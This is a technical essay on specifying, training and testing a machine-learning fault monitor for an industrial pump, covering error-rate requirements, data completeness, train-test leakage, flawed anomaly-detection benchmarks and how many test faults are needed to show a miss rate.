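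An inspector should look closely at how the three original requirements were translated into a combined score, because the score can stay at 0.90 while one kind of error rises and another falls. Paterson and colleagues accept that the developers must show that a model with this score also meets the original requirements. They suggest review by experts in the field or simulation of the complete system.

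Sometimes a system takes over a duty that a person already performs. *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues, 2021) examines a camera system that would take over fire watches at American nuclear plants. In a fire watch, somebody regularly inspects an area while the normal fire protection is out of service or hazardous work is under way. A "continuous" watch can mean an inspection every 15 minutes, and other watches are hourly, every six hours or once per 12-hour shift.

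A camera can easily match these intervals, but they do not specify how small a fire it must recognise or how many false alarms are acceptable. The person on watch might also smell overheated insulation, which a camera cannot. Paterson and colleagues point out that developers who replace human judgement with a model must write down information that is normally left implicit.

### What the owner has to fix

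The derivation gives the monitor's purpose and its main figure. Before anyone can test the monitor, the owner has to specify six things, shown here with invented values for the pump.

| What to fix | Value for the pump monitor |
|---|---|
| Event to detect | Bearing wear, a seal leak or a blockage that would stop the running pump from delivering its required flow |
| Time allowed | The changeover happens at least 24 hours before the pump would have failed |
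| Tolerated errors | At most one developing fault missed in 20, and one needless changeover a year on average |
| *Operating envelope*, the range of conditions in which the system may act | Flow between 60 and 100 per cent of the pump's rating, and water between 5 and 30 °C |
| Permitted actions | Changing over to the other pump, at most twice in an hour |
| Response to bad or missing inputs | No changeover; an alarm in the control room within five minutes; technicians resume their inspection rounds |

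The time allowed depends on how fast the faults grow. If a bearing fails four days after the first symptom, the monitor has three days, or 4,320 decisions, to recognise the fault. A shaft that snaps gives no warning, so no supplier could meet a requirement that included sudden breakages. The owner has to exclude them from the event and rely on the trip instead.

The requirements have to state tolerated errors as rates. Adelard observes that an AI component will not respond accurately to all possible inputs, so it will fail any absolute requirement, such as "detect every fault". The acceptable rate can vary with the seriousness of the error. In Adelard's example, an owner may expect a model that detects structural defects in pictures to perform better on large defects than on small ones. The pump's owner could likewise demand a higher detection rate for faults that stop the pump within days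 than for slow wear, which a monthly inspection would probably find.

The operating envelope needs a check outside the model, because a model returns a score for any set of numbers it receives, including a water temperature of 400 °C from a broken sensor. Some models also report how confident they are, but Adelard advises against relying on these values in operation, because there is little evidence of how they relate to the probability that the output is correct. A fixed range for each reading is cruder than letting the monitor act only when its confidence is high, but much easier to justify.

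A stuck sensor can pass a range check because it keeps sending the same plausible number, and the model may treat this as a sign that the pump is unusually steady. The owner can deal with this by treating a reading as bad if it has not changed at all for ten minutes. Changing pumps would be the wrong response because a sensor fault is not evidence that the pump is failing.

Few people could fill in the whole table alone. Maintenance technicians know how bearings fail, and developers know which error rates a model might reach. ONR found that a correct specification for an AI project depends on combining these kinds of knowledge.

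### Whether the requirements can be complete

Conventional assurance aims to show that a system always behaves correctly or fails safely. This presupposes a specification of the correct behaviour for every input. Adelard argues that a learned component often cannot have one. The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A complete specification gives the right output for every input that the component can receive.
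2. If engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably write ordinary software to produce it.
3. The owner chose a learned model because nobody could write that software.
4. The component therefore has no complete specification.
5. Where the written requirements do not settle the right output, the model's behaviour comes from its training examples.
6. In practice, the training data are therefore the specification.

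Adelard adds that without a complete specification nobody can identify every possible failure of the component.

The second step is open to challenge. Al Rashdan and colleagues also describe a camera system that reads dial gauges at oblique angles. The right output for each picture is easy to state: the value at which the pointer stands. It is harder to write ordinary software that finds that value in the picture. Engineers can therefore define the right answer by referring to the physical world, even when they have no rule for calculating it from the inputs.

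The requirement "change over only if the running pump would otherwise fail within four days" determines the right output at every minute of the pump's life. But engineers learn what that output was only afterwards, and the same readings could come from a pump that fails within four days or one that runs for another year. Neither a learned model nor ordinary software could be right in both cases. The argument therefore shows that engineers may have no complete rule for getting from readings to outputs, so they have to specify error rates. It does not prove that requirements for learned systems must be vague.

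How much this matters depends on the task. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) says that engineers can usually state the desired properties of learned control in precise mathematics, but cannot do so for perception. Running the ENEOS distillation column is a control task, for which engineers can specify the liquid level to hold and the waste heat to use. Changing over a pump is also a control action. Recognising a developing fault is closer to perception, although the monitor has only a few numerical readings to interpret.

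Writers on certification disagree about the last step, that the training data are the specification. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accepts that the dataset is part of the specification and concludes that it must be as correct, complete and consistent as the written parts. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) treats examples as a second kind of requirement, used where the written ones leave uncertainty, and proposes measuring how much of the written specification the examples cover.

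Two papers on ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, take a stricter view. The standard assumes that engineers have completely specified a component's safety requirements. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) objects that a training set is necessarily incomplete, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) concludes that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. Both also warn against treating successful training as verification, because the model has been fitted to the training examples.

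The stricter view is right that a model should be judged against a requirement derived from the hazard, not against its training data. Suppose technicians mistakenly labelled readings from the pump's worn bearing as "healthy". A model that learned to ignore this wear would agree with its training data and let the pump fail. If the data were the specification, the model's failure to warn would not count as an error. The data determine much of what the model does, but the owner needs the requirement to judge both the model and the data.

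*An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommends relaxing the demand for a complete specification where a task involves perception. An owner can do this and still define the plant's safety, because the requirements for the whole system can be complete even if those for the model are not. In the pump's case, the whole system must keep the flow above a fixed value or shut the equipment down in time. An inspector can check this with a flow meter and a clock, regardless of what readings the model received or what it did with them.

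The monitor also has only two possible outputs, and the pump is either developing a fault or healthy. This gives four cases:

| | Monitor changes over | Monitor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fault developing | The standby pump takes over | The flow eventually falls and the trip shuts the equipment down |
| Pump healthy | The standby pump takes over needlessly | The pump keeps running |

The owner can state what the plant must do in each case without specifying which readings should lead to that action. The reply therefore works for the pump, but only because the monitor has narrow authority and there is an independent trip.

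The list of hazards must also be complete. A monitor that switched between the two motors every minute might keep the flow above its limit for a while but burn out both motors by starting them repeatedly. Somebody had to foresee this hazard to set the limit of two changeovers an hour that addresses it.

The reply is also weaker when the owner relies on the model to reduce risk. A model could recognise 19 faults in 20 on a test made up mostly of worn bearings and do much worse in a year when most faults are blockages. The owner therefore has to state the mix of faults the rate applies to, or set a separate rate for each kind.

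### The operating point

Adjusting the operating point to reduce missed faults increases false alarms, and vice versa. ONR found that the owner has to consider this balance when writing the specification. If the specification gives no figure for one type of error, a supplier can reduce the other type by letting the first increase.

Continuous operation changes what counts as a low false-alarm rate. Suppose that a model wrongly reports a fault in 0.1 per cent of its decisions about a healthy pump. An engineer who used it once a month would get a false alarm about once in 83 years. The pump monitor makes a decision every minute, and two short formulas give the result:

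- Needless changeovers a year = decisions a year × false-alarm rate = 525,600 × 0.001, or about 526.
- Warranted share = real faults detected ÷ all changeovers = 2 ÷ (2 + 526), or about 0.4 per cent.

Even if the monitor caught both of the year's faults, it would change pumps needlessly about ten times a week, and only one changeover in 264 would be for a real fault. Limiting needless changeovers to one a year would require a false-alarm rate of about 1.9 in a million. The same effect applies to the stop-sign requirement. At 30 frames a second, a false detection in 1 per cent of frames would mean 18 a minute, so the car must not brake on the result from a single frame.

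At the pump, missed faults and false alarms can both affect safety, because a false alarm can trigger a changeover that itself goes wrong. Setting a low threshold and accepting more false alarms is therefore not necessarily the safest choice. Adelard notes that developers can bias some other systems towards the safer error, as when a face-recognition lock refuses entry in doubtful cases. ONR's weld inspections also have a safer error, since a false alarm mainly creates extra work while a missed defect creates a safety risk.

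Suppose one needless changeover in 1,000 interrupts the flow because the standby pump starts, the healthy pump shuts down, and the standby pump then stops. The table compares three invented thresholds. Its last two columns show how many times a year each kind of error would make the trip necessary.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate per decision | Needless changeovers a year | Faults missed | Trip needed: missed faults | Trip needed: needless changeovers |
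|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 in a million | 526 | 1 in 50 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Middle | 10 in a million | 5 | 1 in 20 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| High | 1 in a million | 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 0.0005 |

The low threshold misses the fewest faults, but the plant needs the trip more than five times as often as with the middle threshold. Adelard notes more generally that extra spurious trips may cancel the benefit of introducing an AI system.

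None of these thresholds meets the owner's requirement. The middle one causes five needless changeovers a year when the owner allows one, and the high one misses half the faults. Two of the engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said customers sometimes gave them clear and precise requirements that proved impossible to meet. One of them said the team discovered this only when it started looking at the data.

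The owner then has to know where each figure came from. The limit on missed faults follows from the hazard, so relaxing it would require a better trip or some other protection. The limit on needless changeovers is more flexible. With five a year, the plant would need the trip only about one extra time every 200 years, so the owner could accept them if the extra wear and disturbance were tolerable. Otherwise, the developers need better sensors, a better model or a different way of using its results.

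### Three positive results in a row

A system can reduce false alarms without changing the model by acting only after several consecutive positive results. Suppose the monitor changes pumps only if the score exceeds the threshold three minutes in a row, and the model still raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of healthy minutes. If errors are independent, the chance of false alarms in three given consecutive minutes is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. The expected number of needless changeovers then falls from 526 a year to about one in 1,900 years. Even a model with a false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent would cause only about one a year.

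The rule adds little delay when faults develop slowly. If the model recognises a worn bearing in only half the minutes, again assuming the results are independent, three positive results in a row take 14 minutes on average to appear, which hardly matters when the monitor has three days to detect the fault. The rule would be useless for a fault that stops the pump within two minutes.

In a real plant, errors are unlikely to be independent. A loose vibration sensor stays loose, and unusually warm water stays warm for hours, so three consecutive readings may provide no more evidence than one.

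Suppose the model still raises 526 false alarms a year, but each one has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another in the next minute. The false alarms then come in about 53 episodes, lasting ten minutes on average. About 81 per cent of the episodes last at least three minutes. If each of these causes one changeover, the owner can expect about 43 needless changeovers a year, only about ten fewer than without the rule. An owner who had assumed that false alarms were independent would have expected almost no needless changeovers.

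Persistence also affects missed detections. Paterson and colleagues note that a car receives many frames of the same stop sign, which give it several chances to detect the sign, but a sign behind a branch may stay hidden in frame after frame. At the pump, 4,320 decisions in three days are no better than one if the fault does not disturb anything the sensors measure. The heat-exchanger leak in Villarreal's simulations was difficult for a similar reason.

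The rule is still worth having against brief disturbances such as a passing lorry. To measure how much it helps, the developers need to record how long false alarms last as well as how many there are. The owner should state the limits as needless changeovers a year and faults missed because, unlike a limit per minute, these figures include the effect of persistent errors. The developers can work out for themselves which rate per minute they need to meet those limits.

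### A requirement that a monitor can fail

The owner can now replace "detect abnormal vibration" with a requirement that a test could show the monitor has failed:

> While the running pump is within its operating envelope and all readings are valid, the monitor shall switch to the standby pump at least 24 hours before failure in at least 95% of developing faults of each kind (bearing, seal and blockage). It shall average no more than one unnecessary switch a year and shall never switch pumps more than twice in an hour. If a reading is missing, out of range or unchanged for ten minutes, the monitor shall not switch pumps and shall raise an alarm in the control room within five minutes.

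A monitor that misses 30 of 200 representative bearing faults clearly falls short of this requirement, but how many faults are needed to show that a monitor meets it depends on the test design. The requirement no longer mentions vibration because that is only one possible symptom. A model can meet the owner's needs by detecting a seal leak from pressure alone, while detecting every vibration is not enough if the model reacts only an hour before failure.

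The words "developing fault" and "needless" are still open to dispute. After a changeover, the supplier may claim that the monitor caught a fault early, while the owner sees nothing wrong with the pump. They can agree in advance that technicians will dismantle the pump after each changeover and measure the bearing clearance, the seal leakage and any blockage. If all three are within the manufacturer's limits, the changeover counts as needless.

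## Understanding the data the system learns from

Suppose the pump's owner has ten years of minute-by-minute readings, more than five million rows, and wants a monitor that recognises 19 in 20 developing faults of each kind. At two faults a year, those rows contain about 20 faults. If 12 were worn bearings, five were seal leaks and three were blockages, the developers have only three blockages to divide between training and testing.

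*Data understanding* means knowing what the data represent, how they arose, what they leave out and how they differ from the data the plant will produce when the system is running. A large dataset is no substitute for this knowledge. Another year of healthy running adds 525,600 rows, at one per minute, but may add no examples of a blockage.

Clean data can mislead too, because a file with no gaps or impossible values may still come from a pump that the plant has since replaced. Cleaning can also remove data the model needs. Adelard lists removing outliers among the usual steps in preparing data, but a run of odd vibration readings may mark the start of a bearing fault, so somebody has to find out why the readings were odd before deleting them.

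### Four properties of the data

In the data stage of AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to write requirements for the data as well as the model. The data requirements cover four properties, shown here with invented examples for the pump.

| Property | Requirement for the pump data | How the owner's records might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the data match the conditions of use | Readings come from this type of pump, with sensors in the same positions | Half the readings predate the present pump |
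| Completeness: the data cover the operating envelope | Each kind of fault appears across the permitted flows and water temperatures | No blockage has ever occurred in winter |
| Accuracy: readings and labels are correct | The label for each fault starts within six hours of the first symptom | The maintenance log gives only the date of the repair |
| Balance: the mix of examples suits the task | Each kind of fault has enough examples to learn from | Twelve of the 20 faults are worn bearings |

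Adelard proposes three principles that cover similar topics: relevance, integrity, and sufficiency and completeness. Integrity includes data security as well as accuracy, so the owner would also have to show that nobody had tampered with the files. Sufficiency means having enough data to both train and test the model.

Completeness is hard to achieve because the data must cover combinations of conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. For the pumps, three kinds of fault, four bands of flow and five bands of water temperature across two pumps make only 120 combinations, but 20 recorded faults leave at least 100 of them without an example.

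AMLAS lets a team proceed with such gaps if it records and justifies each one. The owner might argue that a blockage affects flow and pressure in much the same way at 8 °C as at 18 °C, and a pump engineer could check that claim. It would be harder to argue that a seal leak looks like a worn bearing. If the owner can't justify a gap, the remaining options are to collect more data or narrow the operating envelope.

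Making training data balanced can conflict with keeping them relevant. Adelard explains that data with the same mix of events as normal operation give confidence that the model suits the plant, but contain few examples of unusual events. It suggests that developers may therefore include a larger share of dangerous cases than occurs in operation, such as extra examples of leaks when training a leak detector.

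Training a model on equal numbers of healthy and failing minutes changes what its score means. If a pump has two faults a year and each develops over four days, the pump is failing for about 2.2 per cent of the year. The model may give a reading an even chance of coming from a failing pump when the true chance is about one in 46. Developers can train on the equal mix, but they have to set the threshold using the mix that the plant produces.

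### Why plant records are difficult to learn from

Plants record few faults partly because they are well maintained. If technicians replace a bearing at the first sign of wear, the record stops before the failure. The requirement is for a changeover at least 24 hours before the pump would have failed, but when a bearing is removed early, nobody knows when the pump would have failed.

The labels usually come from maintenance logs, which technicians keep to manage repairs. An entry such as "bearing replaced" may mean that the bearing was badly worn, or that the pump was open anyway and a spare was available. The log may also date a fault too late. Suppose a fault develops over four days and the monitor is required to act within the first three. If the log dates the fault from when a technician noticed it, two days after the first symptom, training on these labels would lead the monitor to treat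 the pump as healthy for two of those three days.

Experts can disagree about how to label the same evidence. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which three specialists first labelled each image by majority vote and then settled their differences by adjudication. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors with the adjudicated labels. With only 20 pump faults, an owner could have a technician and a vibration engineer go through every log entry together.

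Replacing sensors can cause subtler errors. Suppose technicians fit a new vibration sensor whenever they replace a bearing, and the new sensors read slightly higher than the old ones. The model could then learn to recognise an old sensor instead of a worn bearing, and would still pass any test on data from the same period. Adelard describes a similar risk with medical scans, where a model might learn to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive examples. Only someone who knows how the plant collected its data is likely to suspect such an error.

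Some operating conditions occur only once a year. If restarting the plant after its annual shutdown takes two days, the restart makes up about 0.5 per cent of the year's record. A model that raised a false alarm in every minute of the restart could still be right in more than 99 per cent of all minutes. The owner would notice the problem at the first restart, when the monitor switched pumps unnecessarily. Ten years of records contain only ten restarts, however many rows each one produced, and some may have involved a different pump.

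An anomaly detector trains only on data from healthy running, but developers still need examples of real faults to choose the threshold and test the result. They also need to be sure that the training data contain no hidden faults. If the data include a slow seal leak that went unnoticed for a year, the detector will treat the leak as normal.

### Finding more faults

Engineers can get more examples from test rigs, simulators, altered copies of their own data and other plants. Each source makes up for part of the shortage but depends on an assumption that somebody must check.

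*A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* (2023) notes that the popular public datasets of bearing faults come from experiments with overloaded bearings run to failure or with bearings damaged by hand. It is doubtful that such damage resembles ordinary wear. A dataset from Paderborn University contains both artificially damaged bearings and bearings that wore out in accelerated life tests. Its creators found that models trained on the artificial damage did poorly on the worn bearings. For this reason, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues left the artificially damaged bearings out of their experiments in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault diagnosis* (2025).

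Simulation can produce data on faults that would be too dangerous or expensive to create in a real plant. According to Adelard, even the most detailed simulators simplify, and engineers have little understanding of how small differences in the data affect the trained model. Adelard therefore expects it to be hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data, although simulation might fill particular gaps in real data. Hawkins and colleagues add that the simulator may need its own assurance.

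Villarreal's team trained and tested its reactor-pump monitor on data from the same simulator. If the simulator had misrepresented how a seal leaks, both sets of data would have contained the same mistake, and the test could not have revealed it.

Developers can also make new examples by altering old ones (*augmentation*). They might rotate an X-ray image slightly, or stretch and rescale a vibration recording. This teaches the model to ignore differences that don't matter, but a thousand altered copies of data from one leaking seal still contain information about only that seal.

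Vieira and colleagues varied the number of different bearings in the training set while keeping the total number of samples about the same. On each of their four datasets, models trained on more bearings did better on new ones. For the pump's owner, readings from one more failed bearing are probably more useful than another million rows from a bearing already in the file.

Sister plants are the most promising source because their faults are real. Ten similar pumps with two faults a year each would yield 200 faults in ten years, though the pumps may differ in pipework, water, sensor positions and maintenance. Hawkins and colleagues allow data from similar systems if the team states the differences and explains why the data remain valid. The owner can test that explanation by training the model on nine plants and trying it on the tenth. A poor result would show that the differences matter,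 while a good one would be evidence that the data are valid for those ten plants and somewhat weaker evidence that they are valid for an eleventh.

If the outside data are good enough for training, the owner can reserve the pump's own 20 faults for testing, where their relevance matters most. Twenty faults give limited statistical confidence, but they directly test whether what the model learned from the outside data applies to this pump. The developers must not see these faults, as AMLAS requires for all verification data. Otherwise they could adjust the model to handle these faults without improving how it handles others.

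### Leakage between training and test data

*Leakage* occurs when a model's training gives it information that helps in the test but will not be available in service. With machine data, this often happens when developers cut recordings into short pieces and assign them at random to the training and test sets. For example, a piece from 10:01 might go into the training set and the piece from 10:02 into the test set. The two are nearly identical, so a model can pass the test by memorising the recording.

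Keeping whole recordings together only partly solves the problem. Small differences in manufacture and mounting give each bearing its own vibration pattern. If every recording of bearing 7 is labelled "faulty", the model can learn to recognise bearing 7 without learning anything about faults. Testing the model on other recordings of bearing 7 will not reveal this.

Vieira and colleagues demonstrated the effect with invented data for 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three features indicated a fault, and 48 others each identified one bearing. A fault raised each of the three useful features by 1.5, and each also had random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible rule averages the three features and puts its threshold at 0.75, halfway between the healthy and faulty averages. Averaging divides the noise by √3, so the threshold is 0.75 × √3, or about 1.3, standard deviations from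 each, and even this rule is right only 90.3 per cent of the time.

When the test used bearings from the training set, a method called logistic regression scored above 90.3 per cent, which no model could do by recognising faults alone. This leakage would also have led a developer who relied on the test to choose the worse model. Logistic regression beat a small decision tree on the leaky test, but the tree did better on new bearings once the training set contained at least four bearings.

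The same problem affects the best-known collection of real bearing data, which Case Western Reserve University in Ohio recorded on a motor test rig. Its creators used electrical discharges to cut pits 0.18 to 0.71 mm across into the bearings, and recorded each bearing under four loads. Researchers often trained models on some loads and tested them on others, so the same damaged bearings appeared in both the training and test data. A review covering 2008 to 2020 found that 40 of 41 studies that used the collection had designs open to this kind of bias.

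Several studies have repeated such tests with no damaged bearing appearing in both the training and test data, including Hendriks, Dumond and Knox's *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset* (2022) and the 2023 *Closer Look* paper. According to Vieira and colleagues, accuracy in such studies fell from nearly 100 per cent to roughly 40 to 60 per cent.

These figures are hard to interpret. Moving some bearings into the test set leaves fewer for training, which alone could make a model worse. But the collection has only one healthy set-up, and *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out that any division of it causes leakage, so some of the lower scores may still be too high.

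Vieira and colleagues separated the effects by training each model once and changing only the test. They measured performance with the *area under the ROC curve*, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen example with a particular fault a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing scores 50 per cent and perfect separation scores 100. The following averages are for models that used the frequency spectrum of the vibration.

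| Dataset | New bearings | Training bearings in a different condition | Unused parts of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Paderborn | 61% | 92% | 100% |
| Ottawa | 90% | 94% | 100% |

In the first two datasets, the different condition was another load or speed. In the Ottawa data it was a more severe fault, and only some of the test examples came from bearings used in training, which may be why the score rose less. The scores in each row come from the same trained models, so a shortage of training bearings cannot explain the differences between them.

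The practice continues. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers on bearing diagnosis published in 2025. Eight divided the data at random, nine divided it by operating condition, and one gave no method. All reported results above 94 per cent. There is some evidence that high accuracy is also possible when bearings are kept separate. The creators of the Paderborn data reported 98.3 per cent accuracy with what seems to have been a strict separation, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

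How to divide the data between training and testing depends on how the plant will use the monitor. A supplier selling to many sites should put all the readings from any one machine in the same set. The pump's owner needs the model to work only on this pump, so the model can legitimately learn how it normally sounds. But the next fault will be a new one, probably in a new bearing. The owner should therefore keep all the readings from one fault in the same set, train on the earlier years and test on the later ones. Developers who use averages to scale the readings must calculate those averages from the training years alone, because an average over the whole decade includes information from the test years.

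### Benchmarks that make models look better than they are

Suppliers often support their claims with scores on a public benchmark, a shared dataset that developers use to compare methods. Wu and Keogh (2021) reported in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress* that many of the anomalies in several of the most popular benchmarks were so obvious that a single line of code could find them. Some labels were wrong, and some datasets contained far more anomalies than a real system would. In some datasets, the anomalies tended to come near the end of a recording, so a method could score well by favouring the last readings.

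The scoring can be flawed even when the data are sound. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* that random anomaly scores could match or beat published methods under a common scoring rule called *point adjustment*. This rule counts every moment of an anomaly as correctly detected if the model raises an alarm at any moment during it.

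For example, a pump monitor could ignore its sensors and raise an alarm at random in one minute out of 1,000. The pump's two faults that year each last four days, or 5,760 minutes.

- The chance of at least one alarm during a fault is 1 − 0.999^5,760, or about 99.7 per cent.
- Point adjustment then credits the monitor with nearly all of the 11,520 faulty minutes.
- In the other 514,080 minutes, it raises about 514 false alarms.
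- The share of its alarm minutes that count as correct is about 11,484 ÷ (11,484 + 514), or 96 per cent.

With the adjustment, the random monitor appears to detect 99.7 per cent of faulty minutes, and 96 per cent of its alarms appear to be correct. Without the adjustment, it detects 0.1 per cent of faulty minutes, and about 2 per cent of its alarms are correct.

The rule has a reasonable motive, because an owner cares whether the monitor caught the fault, not how many minutes it spent reporting it. But the rule wrongly counts one lucky alarm as thousands of successes and each false alarm only once. The pump's requirement avoids this by counting faults caught and needless changeovers. The random monitor would still catch nearly every fault, but it would make about 514 needless changeovers a year, and the owner allows only one.

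Scores on bearing benchmarks are much lower once researchers remove the leakage. Vieira and colleagues used larger training sets than in the fixed-model experiment, and their best average scores for new bearings were 93 per cent on the Ottawa data, 85 on Case Western Reserve, 80 on Paderborn and just over 80 on a fourth dataset from Hanoi. A neural network did best on Ottawa and Paderborn, while a random forest, a simpler method that used features chosen by engineers, did best on the other two. The team suspects that leaky tests explain part of neural networks' reputation in this field, because larger models are better at memorising.

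Even these scores can make the models seem better than they are. At the threshold that caught 90 per cent of inner-ring faults, the Ottawa model also reported such a fault in 6.5 per cent of the examples that did not have one. For the random forest on the Case Western data, the figure was 27 per cent. At one decision a minute, a rate of 6.5 per cent would produce more than 34,000 false alarms a year.

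Acting only on several positive results in a row would remove some of these false alarms. It would not help if the model mistook the normal sound of a particular bearing for a fault, because that error could recur for as long as the bearing was in use.

### The 2023 pilot and the case for several data streams

Two British regulators, ONR and the Environment Agency, had discussed some of these problems with the nuclear industry before the 2025–26 sandbox. Their *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* (2023) describes a pilot that examined two proposals: a robot for handling radioactive material in a sealed glovebox, and a system for assessing structural integrity (whether vessels, pipes and other structures can carry their loads without failing).

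Human inspectors, supported by modelling, currently find about 90 per cent of structural defects, according to the proposal. AI could recommend places for them to examine, or it could decide that some places need no inspection at all. The proposal's supporters hoped this would spare inspectors unnecessary radiation exposure and free them for more useful work. Skipping inspections would also make any defect the AI missed more serious, because nobody would check the places it had ruled out.

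The participants drew up three ways to bring machine learning into the present process, in which a panel of experts considers the inspection results:

- The model analyses the inspection reports and gives its findings to the panel.
- The model bypasses the panel and makes individual decisions that people can review.
- The model receives data from continuous monitoring and makes "continuous and unreviewed decisions".

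They expected systems at that time to work offline, where the output cannot affect the plant unless a person acts on it. They thought experts would continue to make highly significant decisions at first, and that AI might begin to make decisions directly in applications with no significance for safety, security or the environment.

Noise in the data was one of their main concerns. Natural variation in the training data may make a model more robust, but a different level of noise in new data can still make its output worse. At the pump, replacing a worn cable, which the technicians would regard as an improvement, could make the vibration signal cleaner than anything in the training set, and the monitor might then perform worse. The pilot's report also recommends that, when an owner moves a model to a new operation or phase, the old training data should be presumed inadequate unless shown otherwise.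 An owner who wants to reuse data from a sister plant or an earlier pump would therefore have to show that the data are adequate.

The participants saw two ways to make a system less sensitive to such changes. One is to use a model that receives several streams of data, so that small changes in any one of them affect it less. The other is for the owner to install several models and act only when enough of them agree, for example two out of four.

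Suppose the pump's owner trains four models, one each on vibration, pressure, motor current and bearing temperature. Each recognises 80 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of its decisions. If their errors are independent, at least two of the four recognise a fault in 97.3 per cent of cases:

1 − 0.2⁴ − (4 × 0.8 × 0.2³) = 0.973

The same calculation for false alarms gives about 0.06 per cent, so the vote improves both figures at once.

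Whether a vote among the models catches a fault depends on which sensors the fault affects. A worn bearing may disturb vibration, temperature and motor current, so three models could detect it. A small seal leak may change only the pressure. The other three models then have nothing to detect, and the vote misses the leak however good the pressure model is. The owner needs to know which faults each sensor stream can reveal before choosing a voting rule. Leaks may need a separate rule.

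Separate sensors also do not make the models fully independent. Adelard warns that training several models on slightly different selections of the same data has unpredictable effects, and that errors in the training data can affect them all. The four pump models use different sensors, but their labels come from one maintenance log. If the log dates each fault two days late, all four models learn to treat the first two days of each fault as healthy operation.

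## Testing the system before it is allowed to act

The pump's owner has kept 20 real faults for the final test, and the monitor recognises all 20. This is not enough to show that it meets the requirement of 19 faults in 20, because a monitor that missed one fault in ten would still have about a 12 per cent chance of getting all 20 right.

A static model always gives the same output for the same readings, but it can still have a chance of missing a fault. In ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), Adelard points out that all computer systems are strictly deterministic, but that a learned one has so many possible inputs that engineers do better to consider them in groups. For example, an image classifier might recognise the traffic light in 80 per cent of pictures. The pump monitor's miss rate likewise describes a group of faults, and the uncertainty is about which of them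 the pump will develop next.

### How many faults the monitor must catch

The number of faults needed for a test follows from three steps:

1. If the monitor misses a share p of faults, it catches any one fault with probability 1 − p, and n unrelated faults in a row with probability (1 − p)^n.
2. The owner wants a test that a monitor with this miss rate, or a worse one, would rarely pass. At 95 per cent confidence, "rarely" means at most one time in 20, so (1 − p)^n must be no more than 0.05.
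3. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below 10 per cent, the monitor has to catch 29 test faults without a miss. A monitor that misses 10 per cent of faults would have a 5.2 per cent chance of catching 28 in a row (0.9^28) and a 4.7 per cent chance of catching 29 (0.9^29).

| Miss rate to rule out | Faults caught without a miss | Time for the pump to supply them, at two a year |
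|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 29 | 14.5 years |
| More than 5% | 59 | 29.5 years |
| More than 1% | 299 | About 150 years |
| More than 0.1% | 2,995 | About 1,500 years |

The pump's requirement allows one miss in 20 for each kind of fault. The test therefore needs 59 bearing faults, 59 seal faults and 59 blockages. The pump would take at least 88 years to produce all 177.

If a system misses none of the n faults in a test, the largest miss rate that remains plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes this "rule of three" as very accurate for large n. It also notes that the standard formula for confidence bounds breaks down when the event has never occurred. For 20 faults and no misses, that formula gives a miss rate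 of zero with no margin of error, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 15 per cent, close to the exact figure of 14 per cent.

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good monitors. One that misses only 2 per cent of faults has just a 56 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row. The owner can allow one miss if the test is longer. The chance of at most one miss in n faults is

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

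Suppose a monitor passes a test if it misses no more than one fault, and that misses are independent. The test must include at least 46 faults for a monitor that misses 10 per cent of faults to have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. A monitor that misses only 2 per cent has a 77 per cent chance of passing a test with 46 faults.

The owner has to choose the test before seeing any results. If the owner started with 29 faults and extended the test to 46 only if the monitor missed one, a poor monitor would have two chances to pass. Its probability of passing would rise from 4.7 to 7.2 per cent, above the 5 per cent allowed at 95 per cent confidence.

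The chance that a monitor is good after passing a test depends partly on how likely it was to be good beforehand, so it can be well below 95 per cent even when the test gives 95 per cent confidence. Suppose suppliers offer 100 monitors, of which 90 miss 10 per cent of faults and ten miss 1 per cent. If passing requires catching 29 faults in a row, about four of the poor monitors and seven or eight of the good ones would pass, so more than a third of those that passed would be poor.

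### What the rule takes for granted

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, the rule of three applies when events are independent, there are only two possible outcomes and the probability is constant. At the pump, each fault is either caught in time or missed. For the other conditions to hold, the faults must be unrelated to one another, the test must contain the sort of faults the pump will develop, and the system must not change.

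The rule of three requires independent trials, which is easy to overlook when a monitor runs continuously. An owner whose monitor has run for a million consecutive minutes (almost two years) without an error cannot use the rule to claim an error rate below three in a million, for either missed detections or false alarms.

Minutes without a fault provide no evidence about how often the system misses faults. The million minutes contain about four faults, and detecting all four only rules out a miss rate above 53 per cent. A four-day fault lasts 5,760 minutes, but those minutes count as one test because they all come from the same bearing.

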